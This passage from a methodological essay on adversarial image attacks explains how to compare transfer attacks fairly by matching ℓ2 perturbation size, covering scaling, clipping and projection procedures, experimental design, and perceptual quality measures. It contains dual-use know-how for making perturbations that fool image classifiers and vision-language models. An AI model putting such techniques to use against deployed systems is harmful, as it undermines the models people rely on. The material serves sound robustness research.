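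That is harmless if the researcher wants a direct effect and says so. The second problem is worse, because it can make the direct effect wrong too. It arises when something else affects both size and transfer. For example, some pictures may have steady gradients on the surrogate, which lead to larger perturbations, and may also be easier to attack. Here is an invented case in which neither method nor size has any effect on transfer:

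| Half of the pictures | A's RMSE | B's RMSE | Success of either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gradients | 10 | 14 | 70% |
| Unsteady gradients | 6 | 10 | 30% |

Both attacks succeed 50% of the time overall. But at a measured RMSE of 10, A succeeds on 70% of its pictures and B on 30%, because A's pictures at that size are the easy ones and B's are the hard ones. A regression fits these numbers perfectly with an effect of 10 points per unit of RMSE and a 40-point penalty for B, although both true effects are zero.

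*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists this as one of the standard ways a control variable creates bias. Randomisation doesn't prevent it, as *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing groups at the same observed value of a mediator generally has a causal meaning only if the treatment doesn't change the mediator. Here the mediator is the RMSE, which attack methods usually change.

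Comparing the attacks picture by picture removes the bias in this example, but then B's RMSE is always exactly 4 higher than A's, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of method. Restricting the analysis to pictures on which an attack fooled the surrogate can introduce a similar bias, because the attack influences which pictures remain. Choosing pictures that all models classify correctly before any attack, as *Shared Vulnerabilities* does, avoids this selection bias.

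The solution is to set the ℓ2 size rather than only observe it. Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate the controlled direct effect if it randomises both the treatment and the mediator. An attack study can go further by testing every method on every picture at every chosen size. The three main ways to set the size each change something else as well.

### Stopping at a target RMSE

The simplest procedure is to measure the RMSE after each step and stop when it reaches the target. Chen and colleagues did this in their third experiment, with a target of 15.

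The last step usually overshoots the target RMSE. A sign step of 1.6 can raise the RMSE by up to 1.6, which is a large error if the target is 7. To correct it, one can blend the last two perturbations, with weight w on the newer one and 1 − w on the older one, and adjust w until the RMSE matches the target. The blend stays within the ℓ∞ budget because both perturbations do.

Stopping an attack early keeps its update rule and its path up to the stopping point. It changes the number of steps and therefore the surrogate's loss, which then differs between attacks. It can also leave much of the ℓ∞ budget unused. With steps of 1.6, MI-FGSM could reach an RMSE of 7 in its fifth step, when no pixel value has changed by more than 8. A full run of PGD with the same RMSE may have changed some values by 16. The two perturbations would then have the same ℓ2 size and nominal budget but different ℓ∞ norms.

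An attack that normally ends at an RMSE of 7 can reach 12 only if the experimenter gives it longer steps or more steps. Chen and colleagues tuned their attacks' hyper-parameters to reach an RMSE of 15, so their experiment changed the attacks' settings as well as the size of the perturbations.

### Scaling and clipping the finished perturbation

The second procedure lets each attack finish and then changes the size of the result:

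1. Multiply every value of the perturbation by the same factor.
2. Clip each value to the ℓ∞ budget and to the valid colour range.
3. Measure the RMSE. If it is too small, try a larger factor, and if it is too large, try a smaller one.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible factors each time, until the RMSE matches the target.

This is a bisection search. It works because a larger factor never reduces the RMSE after clipping.

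Suppose the perturbation is (16, 8, 4, 2), ε = 16 and the target RMSE is 12, ignoring the colour range. The current RMSE is about 9.2, so a factor of 1 is too small. A factor of 8 would bring all four values to 16, making the RMSE too large, so the search starts between 1 and 8.

| Factor | Perturbation after clipping | RMSE | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | (16, 16, 16, 9) | 14.6 | lower |
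| 2.75 | (16, 16, 11, 5.5) | 12.9 | lower |
| 1.875 | (16, 15, 7.5, 3.75) | 11.7 | higher |
| 2.31 | (16, 16, 9.3, 4.6) | 12.4 | lower |

The search ends at a factor of about 1.95 and a perturbation of about (16, 15.6, 7.8, 3.9). The first value could not grow, while the other three nearly doubled. The cosine between the old and new perturbations is about 0.95, so matching the size also rotated the perturbation by about 18 degrees.

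If the gradient is proportional to the original perturbation, the change in direction makes the extra size less useful, because the RMSE rises by 30% but the product of RMSE and alignment rises by only 24%. The result is still the best perturbation of its size for that gradient, since the optimum under both norm constraints is a scaled and clipped gradient. If the original perturbation points in a worse direction, the change may improve or reduce its alignment.

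The scaling factor can also be found without a search. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an exact solution for clipping to the colour range. It also handles an ℓ∞ budget if we set each pixel value's limit to ε or the distance to the edge of the colour range, whichever is smaller. The method works because the sum of squares grows linearly with the squared factor until another value reaches its limit. In the example, the sum starts at 340 and has to reach 4 × 12², or 576. The three values that can still grow add 64 + 16 + 4 = 84 for each unit of the squared factor. The squared factor is therefore 1 + 236/84, or about 3.81, and the factor is about 1.95. The second value would reach its limit only at a factor of 2, so no further adjustment is needed.

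Scaling keeps the sign of every value and never reverses the order of their magnitudes, unless the limits of the colour range alter the values. It also needs no new gradients, so testing five sizes takes little more computation than testing one. However, it changes the relative magnitudes, and the attack's path is not adapted to the new size.

Scaling a perturbation leaves its zero values at zero, which limits how large the perturbation can become. In the one-pixel model of PGD, with ten steps of 1.6 and an RMSE of 7, about 14% of the values end at zero. Scaling could then raise the RMSE to at most 14.8, just below Chen and colleagues' target of 15.

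Shrinking a perturbation keeps its direction but leaves part of the ℓ∞ budget unused. For example, shrinking (16, 8, 4, 2) to an RMSE of 7 gives about (12.1, 6.1, 3.0, 1.5). Enlarging a perturbation within the budget changes its direction. If PGD normally has an RMSE of 7 and MI-FGSM 12, a comparison at 9 enlarges PGD's perturbation and shrinks MI-FGSM's, so only PGD's direction changes. Also comparing the attacks at an RMSE below all their usual values shows whether the result depends on this difference, since they all then keep their directions.

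### Constraining both norms at every step

The third procedure enforces the size limit during the attack. After each step, it moves the perturbation to the nearest one that satisfies the ℓ∞ budget, the colour range and an ℓ2 limit. That nearest perturbation is again a copy scaled by a factor of at most 1 and then clipped, so the same kind of search can find it.

*Path Finding I* (2013), a paper on linear programming, gives an algorithm for a closely related problem, finding the best vector inside both an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ box. The algorithm first ignores the box and accepts the answer if it fits inside the box anyway. Otherwise, it fixes some of the vector's values at the box's limits and recomputes the rest.

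A simpler version clips the values first and then shrinks all of them by the same factor. The result satisfies every limit, because shrinking can't break one that already holds, but it isn't always the nearest permitted perturbation. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) compared a simple sequence with the exact solution and found that attack success differed by at most 0.4 points on three datasets. That study limited the sum of absolute changes instead of the ℓ2 norm and attacked models whose gradients were known, so its finding may not fully apply here.

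With this procedure, the attack computes each gradient at an image within the final limits, so it can use a small ℓ2 budget well from the start. An attack that is shrunk afterwards can't do this. However, the procedure also changes the attack's path. Once the perturbation reaches the ℓ2 limit, every later step pulls all the unclipped values back towards zero, and a method designed for sign steps may no longer behave as intended.

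An ℓ2 limit is also only a maximum. An RMSE limit of 12 would not affect PGD perturbations that usually have an RMSE of 7, so this procedure matches sizes only if the limit is low enough to restrict every attack. To reach a larger size, the experimenter has to enlarge the finished perturbation by scaling and clipping.

Shirian and Vadaei's study also shows that attacks matched on one measure of size can still differ on others. All their attacks had a mean absolute change of at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the limits on individual values averaged 12. Their new attack put 19% to 30% of its total change into the tenth of the picture with the largest gradients, compared with about 11% for the others. Its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 points higher than that of the best other attack. Concentrating the change usually raises the ℓ2 size, though. With a mean absolute change of 4 and a limit of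 12, the RMSE can be anywhere from 4 to 6.9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a larger ℓ2 size.

### A full design

At ε = 16, RMSEs of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 would be suitable targets because they are far enough below 16 to let attacks differ in how they spread their changes. Each attack should also run at its usual size, so that the experiment includes the total effect.

Comparing attacks at one ℓ2 size isn't enough, because their ranking may change with size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) finds that the ranking of defences changes with the perturbation budget. Under ℓ2 limits on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ limits on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two.

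Every attack should use the same pictures and, where relevant, the same random starting points, and each picture should reach the target RMSE individually. The number of pictures determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose two attacks, tested with one surrogate and one victim, give different results on 20% of the pictures. With 1,000 pictures, the 95% interval for the difference in success is about ±2.8 points, and many published gains are smaller than that. With 5,000 pictures, the interval is about ±1.2 points.

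The experiment also needs many pairs of surrogate and victim models, because the ranking of attacks can change with the surrogate. The benchmark by Li and colleagues uses ten models in both roles and adds 15 victims not used to tune the attacks. In their results with I-FGSM as the base, FIA beats NAA by about 2 points on a ResNet-50 surrogate but loses to it by about 16 on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network.

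Each attack should get the same number of trial settings and gradient computations at each target size, and it should be tuned on images that are not used for testing. Shirian and Vadaei chose the strength of their method's main term from five values, using 100 separate images for each dataset. On one set of CIFAR-10 test images, the attack succeeded 19.6% of the time with the value they chose and would have succeeded 20.6% of the time with the best value. Tuning on the test images would therefore have raised the published result by one percentage point. They also removed one of the 50 attack steps to make up for an extra gradient computation, and the success rate did not change.

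Random sign noise shows how much harm a perturbation of each size does when its direction is random. A good way to make this noise is to keep the magnitudes from a finished attack and randomise the signs. Before clipping to the colour range, this leaves both the ℓ2 size and the share of saturated values unchanged. Clipping can remove part of the noise, so the experimenter has to rescale it afterwards, one of the uses Rauber and Bethge had in mind. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, includes equal-sized noise as a control alongside its transfer results. The noise should come from a single random draw, because choosing among many draws can favour pictures that are easy to attack.

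The uncertainty calculation has to account for shared surrogates, because nine victims' results on the same adversarial example aren't independent. Suppose B's average advantage over A is 12, 7, 2 and −1 points on four surrogates, each tested with nine victims and 1,000 pictures. The average is 5 points. Treating all 36,000 paired results as independent gives an interval of about ±0.5 points if the attacks disagree on 20% of them. Treating the four surrogates as a sample of possible surrogates gives about ±9 points, so B might not be better on another surrogate. Surrogate effects in published experiments vary at least as much as in this invented example.

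With more surrogates, one can resample surrogates, victims and pictures with replacement, recalculate B's average advantage each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each resample must use the same pictures and models for both attacks to keep the comparison paired. With only four surrogates, this interval tends to be too narrow, and an ordinary t-interval on the four averages is safer.

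Comparing several attacks at five sizes requires many tests, some of which will look significant by chance. Shirian and Vadaei used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Naming one main target size in advance also helps.

The experiment should use at least two of the matching procedures. Scaling and clipping is a good first choice because it takes little compute and keeps the signs. Constraining both norms tests whether the attacks do better when they can adapt to the size limit. If B beats A under one procedure and loses under the other, the result depends on how the experimenter set the size, and a single number for the method effect would be misleading.

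## Which quantity a fair comparison should hold equal

Comparing attacks at equal ℓ2 distance is a suitable way to test whether the total change to an image drives transfer. Finding out which attack is hardest to notice, or which needs the smallest change, may require holding a different quantity equal.

### The case for ℓ2

Attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget produce perturbations of different ℓ2 sizes. The first-order rule uses ℓ2 size, so when two perturbations of the same picture have equal ℓ2 size, any difference in the victim's loss comes from alignment under this rule.

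Another advantage of ℓ2 is that it depends only on the two images. Some measures of visible change, such as LPIPS and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), rely on a neural network's internal features. A perturbation that fools many classifiers probably also changes those features, so holding such a distance equal could remove part of the transfer the experiment is supposed to measure.

### What ℓ2 leaves out

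Moving a perturbation from a patch of grass to a clear sky makes the noise much easier to see but leaves its ℓ2 size the same. The ℓ2 norm also does not measure whether neighbouring pixels change together, or whether the change alters colour or only brightness. Researchers have therefore long added other measures. For example, Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, combined an ℓ∞ limit with SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures.

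*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest set of measurements on this point. The latest version, published in a journal in 2026, tests 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD at ε = 16. It covers nine defences of standard types, a defence designed against transfer attacks, and Google Cloud Vision. It uses 5,000 test pictures that four convolutional networks all classify correctly.

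The table shows seven of the attacks with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The RMSE values are again converted from average PSNR. Transfer is the average over three convolutional victims and a vision transformer. A higher SSIM means a closer match to the original, as does a lower LPIPS or FID.

| Attack | RMSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 34 | 54% |
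| DI | 10.2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 66 | 76% |
| ILA | 12.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 119 | 74% |
| NI | 12.7 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 48 | 65% |
| MI | 14.6 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 48 | 63% |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 60 | 75% |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 1,099 | 95% |

ILA, which disturbs the surrogate's internal features, and NI, which uses Nesterov momentum, produce perturbations of almost the same ℓ2 size. NI changes the images about a third more than ILA when measured by LPIPS, but ILA changes them two and a half times as much as NI when measured by FID. Matching ℓ2 therefore doesn't make the two attacks equally visible, and which one is more visible depends on the measure.

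RFA, an even clearer example, uses an adversarially trained surrogate and has one of the largest ℓ2 sizes of any attack, yet its SSIM is better than PGD's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smooth perturbations that leave the image's structure mostly intact.

Attacks also leave recognisable patterns. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It almost never confused the attacks that use a trained generator network, such as CDA, with the others. A defender could use such patterns to detect an attack, but ℓ2 distance does not measure them.

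### Transfer and visibility at the same ℓ∞ budget

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transferability, because almost every transfer attack changed the images more visibly than PGD did. They also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to compare pairs of altered images, and the students judged the generator attacks to have the worst image quality. But that study used only ten original images, and it compared the attacks at the same ε.

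The measurements support a weaker conclusion. DI (also known as DIM), an attack that uses random resizing and padding, transfers 22 points better than PGD. It scores as more visible than PGD on every measure, but the difference is tiny in RMSE, SSIM and LPIPS and clear only in FID.

The strength of the trade-off depends heavily on the measure. Across all 25 attack variants in the published tables, including PGD, the rank correlation with transfer is about 0.7 for FID, 0.3 for RMSE and 0.2 for LPIPS. With only 25 variants, the last two are too weak to distinguish from zero. FID's stronger correlation could mean that successful attacks look less natural. But FID uses an Inception network's features, and Inception-v3 is one of the victims, so some of the correlation may arise because attacks that fool Inception-v3 also change the features FID measures.

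DI also shows how unequal settings can distort a ranking. It averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the picture, as several later attacks do with other kinds of alteration. Papers on those later attacks often gave their own method several copies per step and DI only one. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim, Zhao and colleagues obtained these results:

| Attack | Copies per step | Transfer |
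|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.4% |
| VT | 20 | 68.6% |
| DI | 20 | 76.5% |

VT trails by 8 points when both attacks use 20 copies, although it otherwise appears to lead by 3. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack of this kind the same number of copies, DI, which dates from 2019, beat all the later ones. They attribute this to the variety of DI's alterations, which changed the surrogate's output far more than the other attacks' alterations did.

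In the main experiment, DI and VT both used five copies. VT had the larger RMSE (11.1 versus 10.2), but DI transferred about 3 points better on average, so larger perturbations don't explain DI's lead. The original problem was unequal computation, which matching ℓ2 would not have exposed.

### Comparing attacks at equal success

Dai and colleagues object to judging visibility at a fixed ε, since an attack that rarely works can score well simply by changing the image little. In their experiment, PGD's success rate was only 32% at ε = 16. They varied ε from 2 to 32 and plotted each attack's success against a measure of image quality.

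At equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better than the weaker ones on almost all the quality measures. They matched PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets, and their images at those budgets also scored better than PGD's. Dai and colleagues therefore call the conflict between transfer and stealth an artefact of the fixed budget.

In their example, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22 to reach about 50% success, while MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over sampled points, needed only 6. If each attack's RMSE was the same fraction of its budget as at ε = 16, the RMSEs were about 15.8 and 3.8. Even without that assumption, MDCSMEF's RMSE could not have exceeded its budget of 6.

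Under the first-order rule, a perturbation with a quarter of the RMSE needs about four times the alignment to have the same effect. This estimate is rough because the loss can curve differently over the two distances and the attacks may not succeed on the same images. But it suggests that MDCSMEF's advantage comes mainly from finding better perturbations.

Dai and colleagues also compared their penalised attacks with three attacks designed for stealth, this time using the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The table gives the results at about 63% success. NIQE estimates how natural a picture looks without comparing it with the original; lower is better.

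| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with penalty | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with penalty | 0.042 | 4.83 |

OPS, which transforms the input image, had by far the lowest LPIPS, although the original attack was not designed for stealth. Because it transfers so well, it can reach 63% with a smaller perturbation.

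The two papers agree more than this dispute suggests. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget, and the results of Dai and colleagues at ε = 16 mostly show the same pattern. The curves contradict only the broader claim that an attack must become more visible to transfer better. An attacker who already uses the full budget gains nothing from knowing that a smaller one would be enough to match PGD's success rate.

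Comparing attacks at equal success rates also has weaknesses. Dai and colleagues include the surrogate in their average success rate, so an average of 50% can mean only about 43% on the seven victims. Two attacks with the same average may also succeed on different victims and different pictures.

The choice of victim can make a comparison at equal success impossible. One adversarially trained model in Zhao and colleagues' study misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered pictures. Its error rate was 22.1% under PGD and 22.6% under MI, despite MI's much larger perturbations, but 62.0% under RFA. MI and RFA can't be sensibly compared at 50% success on this victim unless MI reaches that rate with a much larger budget.

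### Whether people can see the difference

Dai and colleagues used no human judges and list this as a limitation. Their nine quality measures cover different kinds of distortion, but people might not agree with them even when all nine agree. Students did judge the pictures in Zhao and colleagues' study, but the attacks they compared did not have equal success rates. So neither study shows whether people find stronger attacks less visible when success rates are the same.

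Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested visibility more carefully in *SCOOTER*. They recruited 346 people online, screened them for colour blindness and checked that they understood the task. Participants rated whether pictures looked modified, without seeing the original next to the altered version. An attack counted as imperceptible if the average rating of its pictures was within 0.2 points of the average for unaltered ones.

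None of the six attacks tested met this standard. They were unrestricted attacks, which change colours or use image-generating models instead of staying within a pixel budget, so we can't infer from this result how visible an ℓ∞ attack is. But the method would work for the dispute over PGD if one chose a separate ε for each attack, so that all reach the same transfer success rate, and then asked people to rate the pictures.

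### The smallest perturbation that transfers

Minimum-distance evaluation measures the smallest perturbation that fools the victim. This differs from running a minimum-distance attack on the surrogate alone, which may produce a perturbation too small to fool the victim.

In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest budget that works on the victim itself. They run an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the surrogate and submit the result to the victim. If it fails, they double the budget and try again. Once it succeeds, they repeatedly halve the interval between the largest budget known to fail and the smallest known to work.

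Suppose budgets of 4 and 8 fail and 16 succeeds. The search next tries 12. If 12 works, it tries 10, and if 10 fails, it tries 11. If 11 works, the smallest successful whole-number budget is 11, and the search has used six queries to the victim.

Because of those queries, this is no longer a strict transfer attack. An evaluator can still use the search to measure transfer, since the attack computes its gradients only on the surrogate. The search gives a minimum budget for each picture instead of a single success rate. If an attack that succeeds on a picture at one budget also succeeds at every larger budget, the share of pictures with a minimum of 11 or less equals the transfer success rate at ε = 11. The same holds for any other ε, so the minimum budgets give the whole success curve.

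In practice, an image can fool the victim model at a budget of 10 but not at 12, because the attack takes a different path. A search for the smallest successful budget can then miss the solution at 10. Randomized attacks cause another problem, because repeated attempts give them extra chances to succeed.

Wu and colleagues apply the search to 41 attack implementations under four different norms, in more than 1,700 combinations of attack, surrogate and victim. But for an ℓ∞ attack, the search minimises the largest change to any pixel value and does not control the ℓ2 size. To study ℓ2 at a fixed ε of 16, one could scale and clip each finished perturbation and search for the smallest RMSE that fools the victim. The resulting distribution would show the effect of the attack method at every size, not just at a few chosen targets.

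### Measuring a gain in units of budget

A budget sweep can also measure an improvement by how much extra budget the older attack would need to match it. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* sweeps ε from 4 to 14. At budgets of 8, 10 and 12, MI-FGSM would have needed at least 2 more units to match LI-Boost-MI. Two units is 25% extra budget at 8 but only 17% at 12.

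This is more informative than a gain in percentage points, which depends on how many images are close to being misclassified. Plotting success against RMSE as well as ε would help show how much of the advantage comes from a larger ℓ2 distance.

The same paper also rules out extra computation alone as the explanation for the gain. LI-Boost-MI computes 30 gradients in each of its ten steps. MI-FGSM with 300 steps computes as many in total, but its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while LI-Boost-MI reached 45.3%. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that momentum attacks converge within about ten steps and can transfer less well after that. But taking more steps is only one way to use the extra gradients, so this doesn't show that LI-Boost-MI would beat every baseline with equal computation.

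### The question behind each choice

Each kind of comparison answers a different question, so an attack can win one and lose another.

| Held equal or minimised | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | Which attack succeeds most often if no pixel value may change by more than ε? | ℓ2 size and visibility |
| ℓ∞ budget and ℓ2 size | Which method makes better use of the same total change? | Location, smoothness and visibility |
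| Perceptual distance | Which attack succeeds most often for the same visible change, according to this measure? | Both norms, and what people actually see |
| Success rate | Which attack needs the smallest or least visible change to succeed this often? | Which pictures and victims it fools |
| Minimum distance | How small a change is enough to fool this victim on this picture? | Every measure except the one minimised |

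The second row is the right one for testing whether ℓ2 size drives transfer. Matching LPIPS would let ℓ2 vary, and matching success would equalize the outcome the test is meant to measure. For a claim about stealth, the third or fourth row is more relevant, preferably with people as judges. A defender who wants to know how a model performs under a stated limit needs the first row.

If an experiment measures each attack's transfer success at several RMSEs under ε = 16, publishing the full curves lets readers compare attacks at equal ℓ2 or at equal success. The difference in success at a given RMSE measures the effect of the method, and the difference in RMSE at a given success rate shows how much less total change the better attack needs.

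### What recent papers report

Transfer benchmarks still usually fix the ℓ∞ budget, as the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does. Wu and colleagues point out that benchmarks with a fixed budget provide little information about how transfer depends on perturbation size.

Zhao and colleagues found that earlier evaluations usually set an ℓ∞ limit and did not compare stealth any further. Their study and one by Dai and colleagues report many quality measures, including PSNR, but do not explicitly report ℓ2 size. Readers can convert PSNR into an approximate RMSE, so many papers could support a rough ℓ2 comparison.

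Papers on attacks against vision-language models also differ in whether they report perturbation size. The papers on M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 report normalised ℓ2 sizes alongside success rates. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* tests twelve vision-language models and reports success rates at ε = 16 in its main results, but no ℓ2 or perceptual distance. Adding its technique to BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, raised average success on these models from 58.6% to 66.5%. Without the perturbation sizes, readers can't tell whether the method would keep that gain at equal ℓ2.

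If researchers released their adversarial images in a lossless format, along with the exact originals, others could calculate the RMSE of each one, apply a newer perceptual measure or run a study with human judges.
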